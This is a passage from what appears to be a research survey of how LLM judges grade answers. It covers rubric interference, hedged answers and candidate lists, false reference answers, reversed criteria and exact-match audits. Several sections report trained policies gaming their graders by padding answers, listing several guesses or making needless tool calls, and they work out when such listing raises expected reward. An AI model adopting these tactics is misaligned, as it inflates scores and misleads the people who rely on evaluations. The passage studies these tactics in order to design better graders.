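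On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. These figures are consistent, since if each conversation had ten criteria and the changes were scattered at random, about 30% of conversations would have no changes. When the models repeated the same grading, they gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the changes.

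Interference between criteria grew with the length of the rubric. On scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores differed by an average of 0.20 points between grading the criteria separately and grading them together when there were two criteria, and by 0.36 points when there were eight. Reordering the criteria changed at least one of Qwen3-14B's scores on about three-quarters of the questions. After criteria from unrelated conversations were added, Qwen3-32B kept all its original scores on only a fifth of the questions.

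In one example, the response filled in a blank about business ethics with a plausible term and cited no source. When Qwen3-14B graded factual support alone, it gave the response 3 out of 5 and wrote that the idea was accurate but lacked a citation. When it graded factual support alongside comprehension and readability, it lowered that score to 2 and wrote that the response offered no factual evidence. The comprehension score rose from 3 to 4. The response had not changed, so the new context must have caused both shifts.

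Inconsistency of this kind doesn't prove that separate grading is more accurate. The researchers checked the HealthBench verdicts against GPT-4.1's. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they graded criteria separately, while Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B agreed with it more often when they graded all the criteria together, by 4.4 and 2.4 points. These are small models, and GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes. For instruction following, *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges were more accurate when they graded one criterion at a time.

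Li and colleagues planted up to 20 faults in role-play dialogues. A judge that assessed every dimension at once never reported more than about 15. Assessing one dimension at a time removed that ceiling, but the judges then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. If a criterion is met only when a fault is absent, inventing that fault produces a false negative, because the judge marks the criterion as unmet when it was met.

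## Hedged answers and lists of candidate answers

A grader with a reference answer can either identify the response's answer and compare it with the reference, or search the response for the reference. Searching is easier because the grader doesn't have to decide which words are the answer, but it lets a response pass by naming several candidates. If a student is asked which gas makes bread dough rise and writes "oxygen, nitrogen or carbon dioxide", a grader that only searches will give the same mark as it would for "carbon dioxide". Unlike in keyword echo, the response contains the right answer, but the student hasn't shown that they can pick it out.

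### What extra guesses are worth

Suppose a model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and only one answer can be right. The table shows the average credit for listing the most likely answer, the top two, or all three.

| Rule | One answer | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any match earns full credit | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Credit is F1 over the listed answers | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
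| Any wrong answer cancels the credit | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

If a grader gives full credit when any answer in a list is a match, adding answers never lowers the score, so a model scores highest by listing as many as the grader accepts. A benchmark with this rule could score a model at 90% even though its best guess is right only 40% of the time.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that are listed). If one of $k$ listed answers is right and there is only one right answer, F1 is $2/(k+1)$. Two answers therefore pay $0.7 \times 2/3$, or about 0.47, and three pay $0.9 \times 1/2$. More generally, if the $k$ answers already listed have a total probability of $P$, adding one with probability $p$ raises the average credit when

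$$p > \frac{P}{k+1}$$

F1 reduces the reward for listing several answers but doesn't remove it, because adding a second candidate still raises the expected score whenever it is more than half as likely to be correct as the first.

If any wrong answer cancels the credit, a list always fails, because at most one of its answers can be right. A grader can also score only the response's final answer. The model then gets 0.4 on average however many other candidates it mentions, so it gains nothing by listing them or by hiding its uncertainty.

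In question answering, graders usually calculate F1 over words, so the score for listing two candidates depends on the wording. If the candidates are two-word names with no words in common, listing them with a comma between them scores 2/3 when one is right. Adding "or" makes the response a word longer and lowers the score to 4/7. The average score for two candidates is then exactly 0.4, no better than for one, but a policy could recover the gain by leaving out "or". With dates, listing both can score worse than picking one, because wrong dates often share words with the right one. If the reference is October 23, 2018, a response of October 24, 2018 scores 0.67, while "October 23 or 24, 2018" scores 0.75. A model that thinks the two dates equally likely would do better to pick one, for an average of 0.83.

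### How actual rules treat the same responses

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced *SimpleQA*, a benchmark of 4,326 questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer. An LLM judge marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

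The table applies five rules to possible responses. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines the strictest, exact match, as requiring the whole answer to equal one of the references after the grader standardizes details such as capitals and punctuation. Containment requires only that the reference appear somewhere in the response. The last column uses a revised judging prompt from *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a 1,000-question version of the benchmark. Wei and colleagues graded the first and last responses under the original rule, and the other entries follow from the wording of the rules.

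| Response | Exact match | Containment | Word F1 | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | 1 | 1 | 1 | Correct | Correct |
| "I think it was Wout Weghorst, but I'm not sure" | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | Correct | Correct |
| "Either Virgil van Dijk or Wout Weghorst" | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "Either Virgil van Dijk or Wout Weghorst, probably Weghorst" | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | Unclear | Correct |
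| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Word F1 gives the hedged but correct answer less credit than the response that names two players without choosing one. It also lowers a response's score for adding "probably Weghorst", although that is the most useful part of the response.

The original SimpleQA rule accepts hedging and guessing if the response includes the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. Since each question has one answer, a second candidate answer normally counts as a contradiction, even if the response expresses uncertainty. Under Cambridge's biology mark scheme, human examiners similarly may not choose between contradictory statements in the same part of a question, so a correct answer earns no marks if the student contradicts it.

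The original grading prompt didn't cover responses that mention several candidate answers and then choose one. Haas and colleagues noticed this when they had the judge grade each response ten times and read the responses whose grades varied most. Hedges and soft refusals were among the recurring causes of the variation. The revised prompt allows a response to mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, which the judge then grades. A response that never commits counts as not attempted. They made this change so that listing guesses would bring no benefit.

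Whether an uncommitted list counts as incorrect or not attempted affects the final score. Both versions of the benchmark use an F-score calculated from the numbers of correct answers ($c$), incorrect answers ($i$) and questions not attempted ($n$):

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

An incorrect answer adds twice as much to the F-score's denominator as a question the model doesn't attempt. A list therefore lowers the score as much as a wrong answer under the original rule, but only as much as "I don't know" under the revised one. Committing to one guess usually scores better than giving a list under either rule. Wei and colleagues point out that the F-score always favors guessing when the model is more than 50% sure, but the break-even point is lower, at half the model's current F-score. A model scoring 40% gains on average by guessing whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right.

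Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and a chosen penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, the best guess in the payoff example averages −0.2, so a model should decline to answer. Under the revised rule, it could also score 0 by listing all three candidates.

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes a prompt that requests each model's "single best guess" and states that wrong answers carry no penalty. A model that follows this prompt will give one answer instead of a list. The judging prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is looser than SimpleQA's. It accepts any response that "matches, implies or covers" the correct answer and has no rule about competing candidates, so a list that includes the correct answer could arguably pass.

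Mathematics graders have to find the final answer in a long piece of reasoning, which may include candidates that the model considered and rejected. Searching the whole text would give credit for those too. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu et al., 2025) therefore defines grading as two steps. The grader first chooses the final answer from the candidates in the response, using only the question and the response, and then compares it with the reference. The paper's prompt tells the judge to mark the response incorrect if the final answer is unclear. The order of the steps matters because a grader that picks the candidate closest to the reference is only doing a more elaborate containment check. But the trained xVerify model sees the reference during both steps, so it may not keep them separate in practice.

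### Evidence from tests and training

Containment looks safe on ordinary answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check 141 short answers from two language models. Containment accepted two of the 26 wrong answers, while exact match accepted none. Researchers have a good reason to take that risk, because containment rejected only 19 of the 115 correct answers, while exact match rejected 48. But the models were told to give only a concise answer, which left them little opportunity to list candidates, so the result doesn't show how containment would perform when listing candidates raises a model's score.

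Wei and colleagues read 300 responses that their judge had graded and disagreed with it on two. They don't report how many of the 300 named several candidates, and they note that they did not formally study the judge. Haas and colleagues don't report how often the judge grades lists as intended with their revised prompt. The "hedged" percentage they report for each model, from 0.7% to 66.1%, is the share of questions that the judge marked as not attempted, including plain refusals.

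*Gaming the Answer Matcher* tested listing more directly by telling models to give several answers when they weren't confident. LLM judges with a reference answer did not give these responses higher scores, and often gave them lower ones. This is good evidence that the simplest form of the strategy doesn't work, though training would be a harder test.

Two projects that trained models to answer questions with a search tool ran into this problem. *MaskSearch* (2025) tried a reward based only on recall, which measures how much of the reference appears in the response. The policy added large amounts of irrelevant text, and its real performance fell. A length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the researchers observed that the policy then listed candidate answers within the limit. The payoff example predicts this, because a length limit doesn't change the reward for each extra guess that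 fits.

Replacing the recall reward with a language model's judgment raised performance by 34.71 points over the plain recall reward and 19.48 over the version with the penalty. These gains may be overstated, because a model also judged the final performance, which gives an advantage to a policy trained on such judgments. *MaskSearch* doesn't report how many answers were lists or how often those lists contained the right answer.

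In preliminary experiments for *ZeroSearch* (2025), the policy wrote excessively long answers to increase its chance of including the right one. The paper calls the reward exact match, but strict exact match would fail a long answer that merely included the right one, so the check was probably closer to containment. *ZeroSearch* switched to word F1, which scores long answers too low for this to help, though giving two short candidates can still score higher on average than giving one. The paper doesn't report whether the policy started doing that.

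The same incentive can produce excess actions as well as excess words. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to use chemistry software and, in one test, rewarded it for making the required calls without penalizing unnecessary ones. The model made an average of 18.33 calls per question, when 3.15 were enough. About half were repeats, and in 97% of attempts the model used up its allowance without giving an answer. Adding precision to the reward prevented this.

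These accounts establish that policies can learn to cover several possible answers instead of committing to one. They don't provide a false-positive rate for lists or show how quickly listing spreads. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which judge loopholes policies exploit and tracked 14 kinds of empty or deceptive response in mathematics. Their detectors exclude any response with a boxed answer, the usual format for a final answer, so they would miss a response with three boxed guesses. There is also no direct comparison of how judges treat lists with and without a reference. A holistic judge has no reference answer to look for in a list, but it might reward the list for seeming thorough.

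### Honest uncertainty

A list can be an honest answer. The model in the payoff example is uncertain, and a user may prefer two candidates with a 70% chance of including the right one to a single guess with a 40% chance. But a policy could also produce the same list because it has learned that lists score higher.

The policy's behavior when it knows the answer is more revealing. Wei and colleagues asked models the same question 100 times and found that the more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. If a policy nearly always gives the same answer when it must choose one, but lists three when the grader accepts lists, uncertainty is a poor explanation for the list.

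A hedge on a single answer also gives some indication of whether the answer is correct, though not always much. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), where models were not asked to express doubt, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. A grader that rejected every hedged answer would reject the 36% of them that were right, and it would miss the roughly three-quarters of wrong answers that had no hedge.

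Hedges can be more informative when a system is designed to produce them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examined answers in which a model stated what it knew separately from what a source said. One model's statements were right 79.9% of the time when introduced with words such as "certainly", 41.7% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". But the model used no such words in two-thirds of its answers.

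SimpleQA's rule gives a correct answer the same mark whether the model sounds certain or doubtful. The rule neither penalizes nor rewards honest doubt, so training on the verdicts alone gives a policy no incentive to make its hedges accurate. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, score correctness and confidence separately. A judge with SimpleQA's prompt decides whether the answer is right, and a small model trained on human ratings converts the wording into a level of confidence. On SimpleQA, telling GPT-5 mini to hedge when uncertain reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.48 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

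Partial credit for uncertain answers can create another incentive to avoid choosing. FactForm, a grader that Feng and colleagues built for evaluation, treats a response that expresses doubt but gives one answer as a single answer. A response that offers several candidates without choosing gets a basic score of 0.25, whether or not any of them is right. A separate judgment of the response's overall correctness makes up 10% of the final score. This scoring causes little trouble in evaluation, but if it were used as a reward, it would favor listing candidates whenever the model's best guess had less than roughly a 25% chance of being right.

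Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this kind of choice in training. One of their reward functions gave a fixed reward for "I don't know" on school mathematics problems and a larger reward for a correct answer. They predicted that the policy would keep attempting answers if its success rate multiplied by the larger reward exceeded the fixed reward. Across this task and others with a similar choice, no run that started above that threshold ended with the policy mostly taking the fixed reward. Some runs that started slightly below it also recovered, because the policy's attempts improved during training. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test lists, but a fixed reward for an uncommitted list would create the same choice.

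### Questions with several right answers

The SimpleQA rule depends on each question having only one right answer. Wei and colleagues found a question with two, about the year in which an exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce. The exhibition displayed the car in both 2014 and 2015. If the reference gives only one year, a judge applying the rule would treat the other as a contradiction and fail an answer that gave both. The rule, a safeguard against guessing, would then cause reference anchoring. In a sample of 1,000 questions, 2.8% had a problem with the question or reference, such as ambiguous wording, conflicting sources or multiple right answers. Haas and colleagues later removed questions with more than one distinct answer.

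A question that can mean several things can have several answers. The best response might give an answer for each meaning, but models seldom even acknowledge the ambiguity. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 27 of 471 attempted answers to questions with missing context mentioned the gap or stated the assumed meaning.

Some questions require a list of answers, such as all the solutions to an equation. F1 over the items works well for these questions because it penalizes both omissions and false additions. A rule that accepts any match fails here because it gives full credit for a single solution. SimpleQA's rule requires the whole set with no false additions. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the rule rejects both "Malia" alone and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan".

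*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how four mathematics checkers treat such sets when the response puts its answers in separate boxes. Two of the checkers come from verl, a reinforcement learning library. The others are the Math-Verify library and OpenAI's o3 model acting as a judge.

| Response | verl's basic checker | verl's math_verify | Math-Verify library | o3 |
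|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pairs, one per box | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Both runs of integers, in reverse order | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Both lists of four numbers, in reverse order | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Only some of the required triples, one per box | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

The first three responses are correct, so the rejections are false negatives. In the last row, o3 gives credit for an incomplete set. The examples were chosen to illustrate the checkers' differences, so they don't measure error rates. None of the responses puts the right answer in one box and a wrong alternative in another, so the examples don't show whether a policy could gain reward by guessing.

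On 750 ordinary responses to problems that are hard to check, the three rule-based checkers each accepted at most 1.6% of wrong answers, and a language model trained as a verifier accepted 6.3%. The paper doesn't give separate results for responses with several boxed answers, and it doesn't report what share of these wrong answers o3 accepted.

Lyu and colleagues decide which answers are truly correct by comparing only the last box with the reference, which removes the reward for boxing extra guesses. This rule suits their problems because each has a single integer as its answer. It would reject the complete answer in the response with four boxed pairs, because it would check only the last pair.

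## Experiments that change the reference or the criterion

If a grader compares an answer with a reference, replacing the reference should change the verdict. Suppose the answer key for the bread question mistakenly names oxygen as the gas that makes dough rise. A grader that follows the key will reject "carbon dioxide" and accept "oxygen", while one that relies on its own knowledge will do the reverse. Two studies from 2026 gave LLM judges false references of this kind. One concluded that judges follow the reference and the other that they often ignore it, though the results conflict less than these conclusions suggest.

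### False solutions to physics questions

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, researchers at Durham University had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from British school examinations and university textbooks, with one answer per question. Three people also marked the answers, and their majority vote usually decided the human mark. The models marked the answers without a solution, with the official solution, and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by changing the official answer by a factor of ten, doubling its main number, flipping a sign, replacing a zero or choosing a different multiple-choice option.

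The table gives each model's average error as a percentage of the available marks. The human markers' own average error was 5.1%.

| Model | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2 | 7.0 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 36.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 38.4 |

Every model did much worse with a false solution than with none. On these figures, supplying solutions would reduce Claude's average error as long as fewer than about 30% of them were false. The threshold is 16% for GPT-5.2 and 4% for Grok, which gained little from correct solutions. The share of faulty items in SimpleQA was below all three thresholds, though those faults may not have been as damaging as a misplaced decimal point.

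The clearest evidence of reference anchoring comes from the 652 answers that human markers gave full marks, where any grading error is a mark wrongly withheld. On average, the models withheld roughly 4% to 12% of the marks when given the official solution or no solution, and 29% to 60% when given a false one. Even with a false solution, they awarded the remaining 40% to 71%, so they weren't simply matching text. Either they sometimes overrode the false solution, or it sometimes contradicted only part of the answer.

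On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered fully correct. The questions included multi-step calculations, derivations and data interpretation. The researchers treat these cases as the clearest demonstration of deference, but the averages are better evidence, because all five models also gave zero to nine fully correct answers when given no solution and to 12 when given the official one. The count of five probably excludes one-mark questions, because the paper also describes a pronounced cluster of answers on which the models' combined mark was wrong by 80% to 100%.

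When the judges had the official solution, the number of wrong answers that every model gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, but the number of correct answers that every model gave zero rose from 9 to 12. The increase of three could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a correct solution also gives judges a stricter template, leading them to reject valid answers that are worded or rounded differently.

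The models still ranked the answers fairly well when given false solutions. Gemini's rank correlation with the human marks fell from 0.845 without a solution to 0.744 with a false one, and Grok's fell from 0.821 to 0.619. These correlations are limited evidence about training with GRPO, which compares answers to the same question. The dataset has only one answer per question, so the correlations compare answers to different questions. If the reference for a question is false, a correct answer could rank below an incorrect one that matches the reference. The physics study didn't test this, because it had no answers written to match the false solutions.

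### Swapped answers to factual questions

Judges had the most trouble with that missing case in the other study, *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 13 judges on factual questions from four datasets, including SciQ, a collection of science questions. The study replaced each reference with a false one in two ways. A random swap used an answer of the same type from a different question, so the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake, such as saying that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes.

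Every question then had a true answer and a false answer, each written to agree with one of the references. The judges graded each answer against each reference, using the original SimpleQA prompt. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the reference, even when the reference was false.

With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The next table splits these results into the four pairings for four of the judges. Each figure is the percentage of verdicts that followed the reference, and each heading gives the verdict that counts as following it.

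| Judge | True reference, true answer (accept) | True reference, false answer (reject) | False reference, true answer (reject) | False reference, false answer (accept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.8 | 95.2 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.5 | 92.0 | 42.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 99.9 | 96.7 | 24.0 | 92.7 |

GPT-4o's two figures for true references average 97.0% instead of the published 98.5%, but its figures for false references agree with the overall result.

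Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to judges relying too much on their own knowledge. This explanation fits Llama-3.3-70B. When the reference was false, it accepted most of the true answers and rejected most of the false ones. The explanation fits GPT-4o less well, because it rejected about 86% of each kind. GPT-4o seems to have required an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, which no answer could do. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B behaved as if agreement with either was enough, accepting 76% of the true answers and 93% of the false ones.

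When a true answer was paired with a false reference, as in the physics study, GPT-4o therefore behaved much like the physics judges and withheld credit from the true answer. Its accuracy collapsed because it also withheld credit from the false answer that matched the reference.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the standard. Lee and colleagues count following a false reference as success because they want to know whether judges follow the reference they are given. If judges were scored against the truth instead, each accuracy figure for the false references would become 100% minus that figure. GPT-5 would score about 5%, GPT-4o about 50% and Llama-3.3-70B about 64%, so GPT-5, the best of these judges at following a reference, would be the worst at noticing a false one.

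Following the answer key is the right standard when questions are deliberately counterfactual or when the key contains information the judge lacks, such as a fact that changed after its training. If an ordinary key contains a mistake, a human examiner would ideally report it. Neither study included a verdict that judges could use to flag a suspected error in the reference.

### A reference that matches the judge's belief

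Lee and colleagues also tested whether the judges merely had trouble with unfamiliar references. They asked each judge the questions directly and, where its answer differed from the dataset's, used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. For example, one dataset gave "separationism" as the word for the separation of church and state, while GPT-4o answered "secularism". On Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into Google, accuracy was nearly identical whether the reference was the judge's own answer or the dataset's.

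They conclude that judges follow a swapped reference when it matches the judges' own beliefs. The control supports this but also complicates their explanation. In these cases the dataset's original reference contradicted the judge, and judges followed that reference about as well as their own answer. A judge therefore doesn't always disregard a reference that contradicts its belief. These were questions where the judge's answer differed from the dataset's, so many of its beliefs were probably weak, or close enough to the reference for both to seem acceptable.

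Other comparisons suggest that the strength of the conflict matters. For GPT-4o on SciQ, random swaps reduced accuracy by 48.7 points and plausible swaps by 22.0. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 30.3% of false answers that matched a random swap but 94.1% of those that matched a plausible one. Judges also followed the reference less often when it falsely named a famous person than when it falsely named an obscure one. For example, a judge has a lot of knowledge that counts against a reference saying that Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man. Judges also followed the reference less often for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

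### Reconciling the two studies

The plausibility of the altered references explains part of the difference between the studies. A physics solution with a doubled number or the wrong sign still looks like a solution to the question, unlike "Bing Russell" as an answer to a question about Mowgli. The physics references were closer to plausible swaps, on which judges accepted false answers more often.

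The tasks also differ in how reliably a judge can produce the answer itself. It can recall that Mowgli's enemy is Shere Khan, but it has to calculate the force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The physics models gave a mark without writing any reasoning first, and when they weren't given a solution, they were off by 9% to 19% of the marks. A judge that hasn't done the calculation has little basis for rejecting a solution that is off by a factor of two.

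Asking for reasoning first should therefore make a judge more likely to overrule a false solution, and in some tests it did. When the physics researchers prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step, its error with false solutions fell from 36.9% to 25.3%. Much of that improvement came from better marking in general, since its error without any solution also fell, from 18.5% to 10.8%. In the other study, step-by-step reasoning increased GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on random swaps in SciQ from 48.7 points to 66.2, but reduced its loss on plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8. Lee and colleagues read 50 of the cases where GPT-4o's verdict on a random swap followed the reference without reasoning but not with it. In all 50, GPT-4o had overruled the reference using its own knowledge.

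Models trained to reason before answering don't follow this pattern consistently. DeepSeek-Reasoner had an error of 10.3% without a solution but 39.1% with a false one, the worst result of any DeepSeek configuration. The physics researchers suggest that the model used its reasoning to elaborate on the comparison with the supplied solution instead of checking the physics. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 was especially prone to solution fixation in ComplexEval. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B relied less on the reference than the ordinary version did. With random swaps on SciQ, it accepted 76% of true answers that contradicted the reference, compared with 9% for the ordinary version.

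The grading instructions also affect the results. The physics prompt told the models to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict, but also to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct. That exception does little for a student whose final number differs from the key. When Lee and colleagues added an explicit instruction to the SimpleQA prompt to use only the reference and ignore outside knowledge, GPT-4o's loss on random swaps in SciQ fell to 34.1 points. It rose to 74.3 with a different published grading prompt.

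The age of the judges may matter most for current practice. Most of the judges that disregarded references were from 2024 and 2025, and larger models weren't reliably better. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the problem is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. The physics models, including GPT-5.2, are mostly newer and deferred heavily to the reference. If that trend has continued, the greater risk with a false answer key is now that the judge will follow it.

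### Reference quality and attached scores

Even a true reference can mislead a judge if it is incomplete, badly written or no better than what the judge already knows. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) examined this with questions on business and finance, such as how the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership differ. Human annotators labeled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. According to *Unpacking the Biases and Challenges of LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of the paper, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. High-quality references written by people greatly improved the judges' agreement with the annotators and reduced the judges' preference for their own answers.

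This suggests a limit to having a judge model write its own reference answers. If it can't answer a question, its reference will probably contain the same mistake as its unaided judgment, and the other results show that a judge may then penalize correct answers for differing from the reference. A judge most needs a reference on questions it can't answer, but it is also least able to detect a bad reference on them.

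*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) varied the quality of the reference more systematically. It used FLASK, a benchmark with 2,001 human-scored responses, where each reference is an example of an answer that deserves 5 out of 5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns as writer and checker to produce additional references meant to deserve 1, 2, 3 or 4. Five judges, one of which was also GPT-4o, then scored the responses using one reference at a time, labeled with its score.

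DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give responses scores close to the reference's label when that label was 1 to 4. Agreement with human scores generally rose with the reference's score and was usually best with a full-mark reference. The Qwen3 judges benefited only from references that scored 4 or 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5 when it had no reference. A full-mark reference made it less lenient, presumably by showing it what a 5 should look like.

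This experiment changed the reference's text and its score label together, so it can't establish which one affected the judge's scores. The judge might have copied the label, or it might have based its score on a response's resemblance to a mediocre reference. Attaching different scores to the same reference would separate the two explanations.

The essay results in the physics study suggest that the marks attached to example answers influence the models' grades. Without guidance, the five models gave short physics essays an average of 52.4 out of 100, compared with a human average of 66.3. Guidance on content barely changed this. Adding example essays labeled with their human marks, which ran from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20, raised the models' average to 64.0 and cut the error of their combined mark from 13.4 points to 3.2. But the rank correlation between the combined mark and the human marks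 was 0.088 without guidance and 0.034 with the examples, both indistinguishable from zero. The examples brought the marks to roughly the right level without improving the ranking of the essays. Human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, with an average correlation of 0.054, so there was little agreed order for the models to match.

### Reversed criteria

The equivalent test for a rubric keeps the answer and reverses a criterion. An answer that meets the criterion "says that gluten traps the gas" fails the criterion "does not say that gluten traps the gas", so a judge that reads the criterion should change its verdict. A judge that looks only for key terms would mark both as met, because the two criteria share nearly all their words.

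In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested reversed criteria on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using answers from a Gemma model and a LLaMA model. Mistral-7B wrote these criteria, and the researchers inspected them. The verdict changed as it should have in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. Bagaria and colleagues tested no larger judge, so their experiment can't support their claim that the findings don't reflect limited model capacity. The experiment is also weak evidence about the much larger models that usually grade HealthBench answers.

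The failures also don't look like keyword matching.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | LLaMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One met, one not met | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Both met | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Both not met | 82.4% | 64.7% |

In nearly all the failures, the judge marked both versions as not met. Across all verdicts, it marked a criterion as met only about 9% of the time for Gemma's answers and 19% for LLaMA's. A judge that rejects almost everything will rarely change its verdict, whether or not it reads the criterion.

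Some of those double rejections may have been correct. If the original criterion is "recommends the correct dose" and the reversed one is "recommends an incorrect dose", an answer that mentions no dose fails both. Only a strict negation guarantees that an answer meets exactly one version. The paper doesn't report how many of the reversed criteria were strict negations, so the 83.2% and 67.8% failure rates are best read as upper limits.

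A second experiment kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet a criterion and another to violate it, producing 493 usable pairs. The judge gave the expected verdict on both answers in 37.7% of pairs and the wrong verdict on both in 17.8%. It marked the criterion as met by both answers in 21.7% of pairs and by neither in 22.7%.

The judge credited 59.4% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 39.6% of those written to violate it, so the gap $J$ between the two rates is only about 0.20. This assumes that Mistral-7B's answers met or violated the criterion as intended. The researchers inspected the answers by hand but give no error rate, and any mislabeled pairs would make the judge look worse than it was.

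Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without seeing the answer. Its balanced accuracy on HealthBench was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. They see this as a sign that the wording of a rubric influences the judge independently of the answer. But some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even an accurate judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion alone. The reversal experiments were supposed to rule out that explanation, and they do show that this judge was unreliable. A test that rephrased each criterion without changing its meaning would show more clearly whether the wording caused the judge's verdicts.

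## Audits of correct answers marked wrong

A correct answer can lose marks even when the reference is right and nobody is trying to fool the grader. Counts of these losses vary widely between audits, partly because some auditors check the answer against the reference and others check it against the facts.

### Exact match in question answering

Exact match and word F1 came to general question answering from reading-comprehension tests, where systems usually copied the answer from a passage, whereas language models write answers in their own words. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) measured how much this difference matters. They collected 1,490 distinct answers by 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions with short reference answers. Two of the researchers judged every answer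 using a search engine, without knowing which system had written it or whether it was a reference. A third settled the 202 disagreements.

The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the systems. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correct answers that exact match marked wrong.

| System | Exact match | Human judgment | Correct answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 71.4 | 82 |
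| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 75.8 | 55 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | 27 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 22 |

Showing InstructGPT 64 sample questions and answers raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its real accuracy by only 4. Most of the apparent gain probably came from learning to answer in a few words. The grading errors also changed the ranking. EMDR², which looks up passages before answering, had the highest exact-match score, but people rated InstructGPT higher when it had been shown the samples.

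About half of the 493 missed answers meant the same as a reference. Another 21% answered questions that have many acceptable answers, and 15% were either more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". The remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references. Kamalloo and colleagues added the newly accepted answers to the reference lists and rescored the systems. This can only raise scores, so a system that had matched a wrong reference kept its credit.

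LLM judges accepted most of the 493 correct answers that had been marked wrong. Given the reference, InstructGPT rejected 149 of them and GPT-4 rejected 137. But InstructGPT accepted 30 of 47 of its own unsupported answers, written without examples, while GPT-4 accepted nine.

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) introduced EVOUNA, a collection of human-labeled answers from five systems. On Natural Questions, string matching marked 61.8% of GPT-4's answers and 65.4% of Bing Chat's as correct, while human judges marked about 80% correct for both.

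### Equivalent answers in mathematics

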